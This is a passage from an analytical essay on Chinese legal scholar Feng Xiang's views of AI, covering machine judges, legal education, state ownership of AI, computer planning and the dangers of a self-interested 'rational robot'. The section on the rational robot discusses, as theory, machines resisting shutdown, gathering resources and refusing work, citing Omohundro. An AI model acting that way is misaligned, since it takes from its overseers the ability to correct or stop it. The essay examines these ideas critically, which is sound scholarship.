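The Shanghai lecture isn't much clearer. A graduate student asked whether AI has the right to decide who lives, as when a driverless car hits a pedestrian to save its passengers. In Wenhui Bao's account, Feng replied by asking whether machines that had overtaken people would still accept human control. Another listener asked which fields AI could not enter. Feng named religion and human companionship but didn't mention the courts. He said machines were capable of entering those two fields but would stay out because people refused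 them.

His 2011 defence of mediation at the Fangshan court offers a better clue, though it is about human judges, so applying it to machines is an inference. Feng distinguished litigation, a technical contest between opponents, from mediation, in which judges must persuade patiently and put themselves in the parties' place. He feared that judges who cared only about statutes and procedure would lose their professional ethics and become corrupt. Although he put just results before procedure, he said he didn't want to abolish due process.

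A machine that matched facts to statutes would do the part of a judge's work that Feng valued least. It might also suggest a fair settlement, but Feng's mediator has an ethical duty to the parties, and it isn't clear that a machine can have one. Chesterman (2022) has a similar worry in *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge*. He thinks China's use of AI in the courtroom implies treating the parties as means to an end.

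Feng's premises can also support a machine judge. If the result matters more than the procedure, and a machine reached fairer results at less expense, he would have little reason to insist on a human. His complaint that companies impose hard rules without consulting anyone is about procedure. If a company's rule turned out to be fair, he could object to it only by valuing procedure for its own sake, which he mocked jurists for doing in 2011.

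### AI in Chinese courts

When Feng gave his lecture, a machine judge was still a long way off in China. Zuo Weimin's *热与冷* ("Hot and Cold", 2019) compares official enthusiasm for legal AI with what judges told him. Some judges in one city said their court's system for finding similar cases didn't find close matches. Its cases came from a few provinces, such as Henan and Shandong, and from scattered years, so many judges turned to commercial search engines. In Jiangsu, some lower-court judges said they didn't use the province's "smart trial" system at all. A well-known system in Shanghai mainly checked whether evidence was in the proper form.

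Zuo puts part of the blame on the data. China has the world's largest public database of judgments, but a published judgment contains little about how the judges reached it. Their discussions and internal reports are not published online, nor are any political or social considerations behind the result. This matters for Feng's view of judging, although Zuo doesn't cite him. A machine trained on these documents would learn much more about how courts justify their decisions than about how judges make them or persuade the parties to settle.

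Zuo's interviews describe the tools of 2018, before language models could draft a passable judgment, so they are a poor guide to what judges were using in 2025 or 2026. Official policy is easier to establish. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court issued opinions on the use of AI in the courts. Under these opinions, AI may not replace the judge however far the technology develops, and its output is only for reference. The court also set 2025 as the target for a fairly complete system of judicial AI, though this doesn't show that the tools work or that judges trust them.

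In Feng's terms, the ban on machine judges is itself a soft rule. A judge with too many cases can sign what the machine has drafted, and nobody may notice. In *人工智能时代的法律议论* ("Legal Argumentation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"), Ji Weidong accepts that AI can make rulings more consistent and predictable, but similarly warns that legal argument may become an empty formality, and that algorithms may discriminate. Ji wants legal experts to supervise the systems and designers to leave room for interpretation. A court could harden the ban somewhat by having judges record their own reasons before they see the machine's answer.

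### What should lawyers learn?

Feng had complained about legal education for years before he wrote about AI. In a talk at Tsinghua in November 2009, he described courses made up of concepts, clauses, standard explanations and cases for students to memorise. One student had told him that a week's work was enough for each course. Teachers and authors would go through the rules in America, France, Japan and Germany, and reach China in the last chapter.

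He was harsher in a dialogue held in Wuhan in May 2014 and published as *中国法治与法学出路答客问* (2014) ("Questions and Answers on the Way Forward for China's Rule of Law and Legal Scholarship"). There he calls legal education a failure and its doctrine circular, because scholars take a principle from a statute, often a foreign one, use it to interpret the clauses, and then "discover" the same principle in them. Even so, he advised undergraduates to spend two years learning the doctrine, because it would be useful for dressing up reports to their bosses, and the next two criticising it in the light of problems they had met outside the classroom.

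Feng didn't apply this to AI, but it looks like bad news for his graduates, because machines are good at routine legal paperwork. Zuo cites an American test in which a program checked five confidentiality agreements with 95% accuracy in 26 seconds, while 20 experienced lawyers averaged 85% and took 92 minutes. Feng wanted students to practise thinking, speaking and debating, and to study politics, history and some social science. That was sensible advice, but language models can now argue fluently too. The fieldwork he recommended may remain a human job for longer, because it depends on trust. Feng noted that country people don't confide in a graduate who puts on the airs of an official.

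Other Chinese scholars disagree about how to improve research on law and AI. Zuo wants law schools to hire statisticians and computer scientists and to teach courses on legal data and AI. By his count, Chinese publications on law and AI rose from 10 to 15 a year before 2016 to 288 in 2017, but most of their authors knew little about how the technology worked. Liu Yanhong (2019), in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A Critique of Anti-Intellectualism in AI Law Research"), dismisses much of this work as a bubble. Liu complains of arbitrary combinations of "AI + law" and of invented problems, and wants scholars to return to the methods of legal doctrine.

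Liu therefore recommends something close to what Feng considers the problem. Liu is criticizing a whole field, but the criticism would apply to some of Feng's predictions, such as his remark about endlessly complicated machine-made laws, for which he gives no evidence. It applies less well to hard rules, which already affected anyone with a phone. Doctrine is also still useful here, because someone has to work out whether contract law allows a company to enforce the terms behind an "agree" button.

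### "Constitutional voids"

According to Mishra, Feng argues in the book that China's legal reforms are incomplete and don't fit the country's history. Feng calls the gaps "constitutional voids". Mishra doesn't list them, but Feng's earlier remarks suggest what he may have meant. In 2009 Feng said that most law courses had lost touch with the constitution, although it is supposed to underlie every other law. In the Wuhan dialogue he added that the textbooks never mention the Communist Party or how it appoints, rewards and disciplines officials, which he regards as the core of the system.

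Feng's alternative is a law rooted in China's own history, by which he mostly means the revolution. In the Fangshan piece he praises the "Fengqiao experience", a policy of settling disputes on the spot with the help of local people. In Wuhan he proposed rebuilding legal terms from Chinese practice and gave the example of *quan* (权), the word for a right. The ancient philosopher Xunzi associated it with weighing things, Mao used it for the rights of labour, and migrant workers had since given it the sense of a right to unite. Feng thinks the textbook language of citizens and rights can't express all this.

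The example is good because a translated term can hide what people are fighting about. But Feng can't require ideas to be Chinese in origin, because Marxism came from abroad, as he admits in the Fangshan piece. If the test is whether an idea suits Chinese conditions, a foreign one such as judicial review might pass. Feng also supports some checks on officials. In Wuhan he said that officials should accept less legal protection than ordinary people, who need more freedom of speech and more privacy to supervise them.

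The voids also matter for hard rules. Feng wants the government to supervise the companies that write them, and a government can write hard rules itself. People would then need a way to challenge the official who approved the code, or the statute behind it. Mishra reports that the book dwells on how difficult public oversight and judicial review are in China and calls for practical constitutional reforms. Without such reforms, Feng's remedy would give the state more control over the rules, but the public would have little more say over them than it has over a company's terms.

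## Who should own the machines

Feng wants the state to own what AI companies build, not just supervise the companies. According to Mishra, in the last chapter of *I Am Alpha* he imagines a future in which the state owns and guides AI systems, machines do the work, everyone shares what they produce, and people spend their time on intellectual and creative pursuits. Mishra doesn't name the title essay, but it is probably this chapter or part of it, since no other chapter is entirely about AI.

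Mishra's summary leaves out most of the reasoning, but Feng makes the economic case in an English essay from the same year, *AI Will Spell The End Of Capitalism*, in fewer than a thousand words. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, published the essay with the Washington Post after Feng spoke at its workshop on AI in Beijing that March. Mishra quotes the essay when describing the chapter, so the two probably share an economic argument. But Mishra also says that the chapter covers human-machine ethics and the end of human exceptionalism, which the essay barely discusses. Feng's Shanghai lecture of April 2019 is a better guide to those subjects.

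### From lost jobs to state ownership

Feng thinks a market economy can be unequal and still function, as long as industry employs most people. He argues that AI will end this by spreading into every kind of work. If private companies own the robots, the money that once went to workers will go to a few "data billionaires", and the unemployed will have no claim on it. He imagines the owners replying that they are neither an employment agency nor a charity. He doesn't expect them to share voluntarily, and mentions the profits Google and Apple keep in offshore havens. He concludes that the state must take over AI and support everyone according to need. He calls the end of wage labour the dream of communism.

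Feng also argues for state control on the grounds that AI is dangerous. He compares advanced AI to nuclear and biochemical weapons, which he says only a strong and stable state can keep safe. Wenhui Bao reports that in Shanghai he named military AI and unemployment as the two great challenges, and said that smart weapons were already in wide use in Libya's civil war. The argument from danger would hold even if everybody kept their jobs, but it supports state control of weapons much better than state control of a company's payroll software.

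Feng doesn't make clear how much the state would have to own. He writes of "socializing or nationalizing" AI, but also of a "planned market economy" and of AI that is "properly regulated". His favourable example is China, where Alibaba and Tencent are private companies. He says they behave better than their Western counterparts because the state monitors them. If he is right that monitoring works, the state has less reason to own them.

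Boing Boing's *Chinese law professor* (2018) quoted the essay's closing paragraphs that May. In Quillette's *Will AI Spell the End of Capitalism?* (2022), Michael Timothy Bennett, an AI researcher, and Sean Welsh, who writes on robot ethics, accuse Feng of presenting a false choice between AI oligarchs and a one-party state. They argue that laissez-faire capitalism no longer exists, because governments already regulate companies, break up monopolies and redistribute income. Britain's government spent less than a tenth of GDP in the nineteenth century and now spends about a third, half of it on health, education and welfare.

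### Dividing the gains

A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each earning 100,000 yuan a year, and replaces 80 of them with AI. It saves 8 million yuan a year in wages and spends 2 million on the AI. If its sales and prices stay the same, that leaves 6 million a year to divide.

| Arrangement | Private owners get | The state keeps | Each of the 80 former workers gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private ownership, no tax | 6 million | 0 | 0 |
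| Private ownership, 50% tax on the gain, all passed on | 3 million | 0 | 37,500 |
| State ownership, all passed on | 0 | 0 | 75,000 |
| State ownership, half passed on | 0 | 3 million | 37,500 |

The workers do best, at 75,000 yuan each, when the state owns the firm and passes on everything. They get the same income from a 50% tax on private owners as from a state that owns the firm but keeps half for itself, so their income depends on how much the state hands over as well as on who owns the machines. A 100% tax would also give them 75,000 yuan each, but the owners would then have no reason to buy the AI, and the manager of a state firm may not have much reason to buy it either.

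Feng doesn't mention compensating the owners, which could also cost a great deal. If investors expect a return of 5%, an extra 6 million yuan a year adds 120 million to the value of the firm. A state that borrowed this sum at 5% to pay the owners would owe 6 million a year in interest, leaving nothing for the workers. Nationalisation therefore helps the workers only if the state pays less than the full price, or buys before investors see the gain coming.

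If competing firms bought the same AI and cut their prices, much of the 6 million would go to customers. Feng assumes that the owners' intellectual property will prevent this by letting them charge rents. But in *The End of Intellectual Property*, Feng had argued that such monopolies can't last when copying is cheap.

Feng's best answer to supporters of taxation is that a company can avoid the 50% tax by moving its profits offshore, while a state that owns the company collects the money directly. But a government too weak to tax a company will probably struggle to nationalise it. And if the workers live in Indonesia and the AI company is in California, Indonesia can't nationalise it.

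Some forms of public ownership also don't require the state to run anything. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a public fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. A government could buy shares in AI companies in the same way. In 2016, however, Alaska's governor cut the dividend by about half to save money, so even a well-established payment depends on politics.

In *AI已经到来，共产主义还会远吗?* ("AI Has Arrived, Can Communism Be Far Behind?"), the Fudan University economist Kou Zonglai (2018) shares Feng's premise that machines will replace people in all mass production. Yet Kou sees three ways forward: people can invent what AI can't, work in markets too small to justify using AI, or reach the communism Marx described, in which they work because they want to. Kou admits that much of this is guesswork and invites readers to take it as science fiction. Feng's premises imply an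 urgent need to share the gains, but they don't show that this has to be done through state ownership.

### Jobs and fortunes in 2025

Bennett and Welsh point out that Der Spiegel has run covers about robots and mass unemployment since 1964. Earlier false alarms are weak evidence that Feng is wrong, though, because workers displaced in the past could move to jobs that machines couldn't do, and he expects AI to take those jobs too.

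Studies from 2025 found some damage but nothing like mass unemployment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records to study the occupations most exposed to AI. It found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25, while employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked Danish surveys on chatbot use to official records and found no significant effect on pay or hours in 11 exposed occupations. Both studies cover only the first few years of chatbots, so they can't rule out much larger losses from later systems. The American result suggests that the losses may begin with people who never get hired, who would be missing from my invented firm's list of 80.

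Wealth was already concentrating. In October 2025 Nvidia, which designs the chips most AI companies use, became the first company to reach a market value of $5 trillion. Pension funds own some of its shares, but the richest tenth of American households own more than four-fifths of all shares held by households. Feng was right to expect great fortunes from AI, but he expected them to come from data, and Nvidia sells hardware. Nationalising data would not have captured this wealth. This wealth also grew without mass unemployment, so the case for sharing it doesn't depend on people losing their jobs first.

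In Shanghai, a communications student asked Feng whether his view that AI leads to communism was a new path within Marxism or a detail added to its theory of how societies succeed one another. Feng replied that the new technology would test the classic theories, in the spirit of Mao's essay *On Practice*, and that this was nothing to fear. But he didn't say what result would count against them. One possible result is a country where private companies own the AI that does most of the work, and taxes keep everyone comfortable for decades.

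### Can a computer plan an economy?

A state that owned the machines would have to decide what they should make. Feng thinks AI could help it do so without relying on market signals, because AI can process huge amounts of information through feedback loops. To support this, he said in the lecture that a Soviet mathematician had proposed a comprehensive model in the 1960s of how a planned economy could succeed or fail, and had won the Nobel prize in economics. Feng concluded that planning had merely come too early, and that a future plan might take account of every person's needs.

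He must have meant Leonid Kantorovich, the only Soviet economist to win the prize, but he got the story partly wrong. Kantorovich did his key work in 1939, after a plywood trust asked how to divide different kinds of wood among its machines to get the most output. He shared the 1975 prize with Tjalling Koopmans, who worked in the United States, for the theory of how best to allocate resources. Kantorovich's method, linear programming, finds the highest output a producer can reach within fixed limits. It also gives each limit a "shadow price". If one more hour on a saw would let the factory make two more boards, the hour is worth two boards. Kantorovich hoped to use such prices to improve Soviet planning. But the prize wasn't proof that a planned economy would work, and airlines and oil refiners in market economies use the same mathematics.

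The method works only if someone can tell the computer how much wood there is, how fast each saw runs and what the boards are for. A faster computer can't make up for information the planner doesn't have. Friedrich Hayek had made this problem central to his case against planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). The knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, he argued, and much of it is local and soon out of date, such as a shipper's knowledge that a steamer is about to sail half empty. Prices let people use such knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

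The best reply is that machines now record much of what Hayek thought no central office could gather. In 1967 the Polish economist Oskar Lange called the market a computing device of the pre-electronic age. In *Towards a New Socialism* (1993), Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell proposed that planners use computers to collect figures directly from workplaces and adjust production to what shoppers buy. A supermarket chain now does something similar when it uses data from its tills to detect that a branch is running out of milk. AI can also extract information from messages and pictures that nobody would have entered in a spreadsheet.

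This answers Hayek well in the case of milk, but it is less convincing for knowledge that doesn't exist until someone has to choose. A baker may not know how much she would give up for a faster oven until she sees the price, and nobody can record the demand for a product that no one has invented. People may also lie to the planner. Soviet managers hid spare capacity because a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the next year.

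Writing in Quillette, Bennett and Welsh add an argument from machine learning. A learning system has to balance exploitation, which means doing what has worked so far, with exploration, which means trying something that may work better. They argue that even an ideal AI planner would do best to copy itself, divide up the work and let each copy adapt to local conditions, because many independent attempts reveal more than a single attempt. This argument is more persuasive than their claim that AI merely mimics its training data and fails at anything new, which no longer fits the best models. But it supports spreading decisions out, which a state could do by owning a hundred AI laboratories and letting them compete.

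They also allow an exception for cases where one failure could be as bad as everyone failing. They write that it is better for fewer people to have access to a button that ends the world. Feng puts AI in this category by comparing it with nuclear weapons. If he is right about the danger, their reasoning supports tight control of the most dangerous systems, but not central planning of ordinary goods such as bread and shoes.

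### The state as owner

Mishra directs the charge of "naive sanguinity" at the whole path from AI labour to shared abundance. The charge is especially apt for the assumption that a state that owned the machines would share their output fairly. Feng gives detailed reasons to distrust companies but trusts the state with much more power than any company has.

Feng praised the street cameras in Shanghai. Wenhui Bao reports him as saying that no government collects data better than China's, and that police can now easily solve cases that used to be hard. He treated the cameras' drawbacks as a matter of privacy, but the cameras also give the state power over people. In the invented firm, the 80 former workers would depend on the state for their income, and the same state would know where they went and whom they met. A worker would have good reason not to protest against a cut in the payment.

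Bennett and Welsh compare Chinese citizens' phones to the telescreens in Orwell's *1984*. They argue that people who are afraid to speak will also avoid risky, creative thinking, and they predict long-run economic stagnation. China's strength in AI makes this prediction look doubtful so far, but a country can do well in technology and still silence people who would complain about how it divides the proceeds.

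In the same lecture, Feng said that smart technology would draw the government further into business than in the industrial age, and that this was bad for a healthy socialist market economy. But he also presented the nationalisation of data, with the government deeply involved in making rules, as a possible road to communism. He doesn't reconcile these views. An independent body that could audit the state's use of data would be an obvious first step towards reconciling them.

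### The rational robot

Feng was much gloomier about the machines themselves. The student who asked him about the driverless car had cited the first of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. In Asimov's stories, a robot must not harm people, must obey them unless this would cause harm, and may protect itself only when doing so conflicts with neither duty. Feng objected that these laws take the human point of view and make the robot a servant.

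He also pointed out that people don't have a single set of interests to teach machines. Different trainers will give machines different values, and the first principle of a capitalist society is self-interest. A machine that learned self-interest would fight for its own advantage and become what Feng called a "rational robot", after the economists' model of a rational person. He said this would begin humanity's destruction.

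The rational robot is a different danger from the data billionaire. A billionaire's obedient robot makes its owner rich, and a new owner could put it to better use, but a rational robot wouldn't obey its new owner either. A machine can also become dangerous without learning from capitalists. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a machine with almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, since both help it reach the goal. A state-owned machine that managed the grain supply would have the same reason. State ownership would prevent rational robots only if they learned self-interest mainly from their owners, and Feng doesn't show that they do.

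Other Chinese writers who start from Marx stay closer to the question of ownership. Yuan argues in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* that AI differs fundamentally from people, and that whether it serves or endangers society depends on the mode of production. Feng agrees about production in his English essay, but in Shanghai he told a physics teacher that AI is not an imitation of humanity. He said that dogs and people each have their own kind of intelligence, and that machines, if they became conscious, would develop as a new species in ways people couldn't control. Humans might survive as their pets, he said, crediting the idea to Elon Musk.

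This is hard to fit with his communism, which needs machines to do the work that people no longer want to do. If machines are tools, the state can own them, but then it makes little sense to complain that Asimov turned them into servants. If they become a conscious species, the complaint is serious, and it applies to a state that owns them as much as to a company. Feng ends the English essay with "Robots of the world, unite!", a play on Marx and Engels's call to the workers, but robots that did so might refuse the work his communism needs from them.

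In *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Xia proposes replacing value alignment, the effort to make AI follow human values, with "value symbiosis", in which people and machines benefit and recognise each other. This could avoid a master-servant relationship. But mutual recognition would presumably include a machine's right to refuse work, so Feng's plan for universal welfare would depend on the machines' consent.

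### What people might refuse

The questions printed in Wenhui Bao were mostly about how people would live with machines. Nobody asked who would control the state once it owned the machines, or objected to the cameras. This doesn't show that the audience agreed with Feng, because the newspaper may have chosen the questions and it was hard to challenge the government at a public lecture in Shanghai. When a magazine editor asked what communities would look like in an age of algorithms, Feng answered that online groups form around shared tastes and values. He said this undermines the assumption that freer discussion leads to better decisions, on which he thinks Western democracy rests. The same problem would affect any public debate about how to share the output of state-owned AI.

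Feng thought people could close two fields to machines, one of which was religion. He said that some people might worship machines but that other religions would keep their followers. He called refusal very difficult but still possible, and took up a Caltech scientist's speculation about the limits of carbon-based life. People who wanted to live much longer would have to replace all their organs and become another form of life. Perhaps carbon-based life throughout the galaxy had faced this choice and refused, choosing to die at home rather than explore space as something else.

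Feng's account of how companies design their products shows why refusal would be so hard. He said that phone makers study people's habits and inborn tendencies so that users can't break away, and compared them to McDonald's, which developed flavours that children everywhere like. He similarly worried that the successors of Xiaoice, a Microsoft chatbot that writes poems, would shape children's taste from an early age, until only a few academics still read the great Tang poet Du Fu. He didn't care whether Xiaoice itself could equal Du Fu.

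That prospect is awkward for Feng, who hopes that AI will free people for creative work. Bell (2026), in *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, observes that Confucianism and communism both promise freedom from material necessity, and asks what should follow. In Feng's future, people would have time to write poems but might have grown up preferring those written by machines. Xiaoice was also designed as a companion, so a lonely person could already accept from a machine what Feng hoped humanity would refuse.
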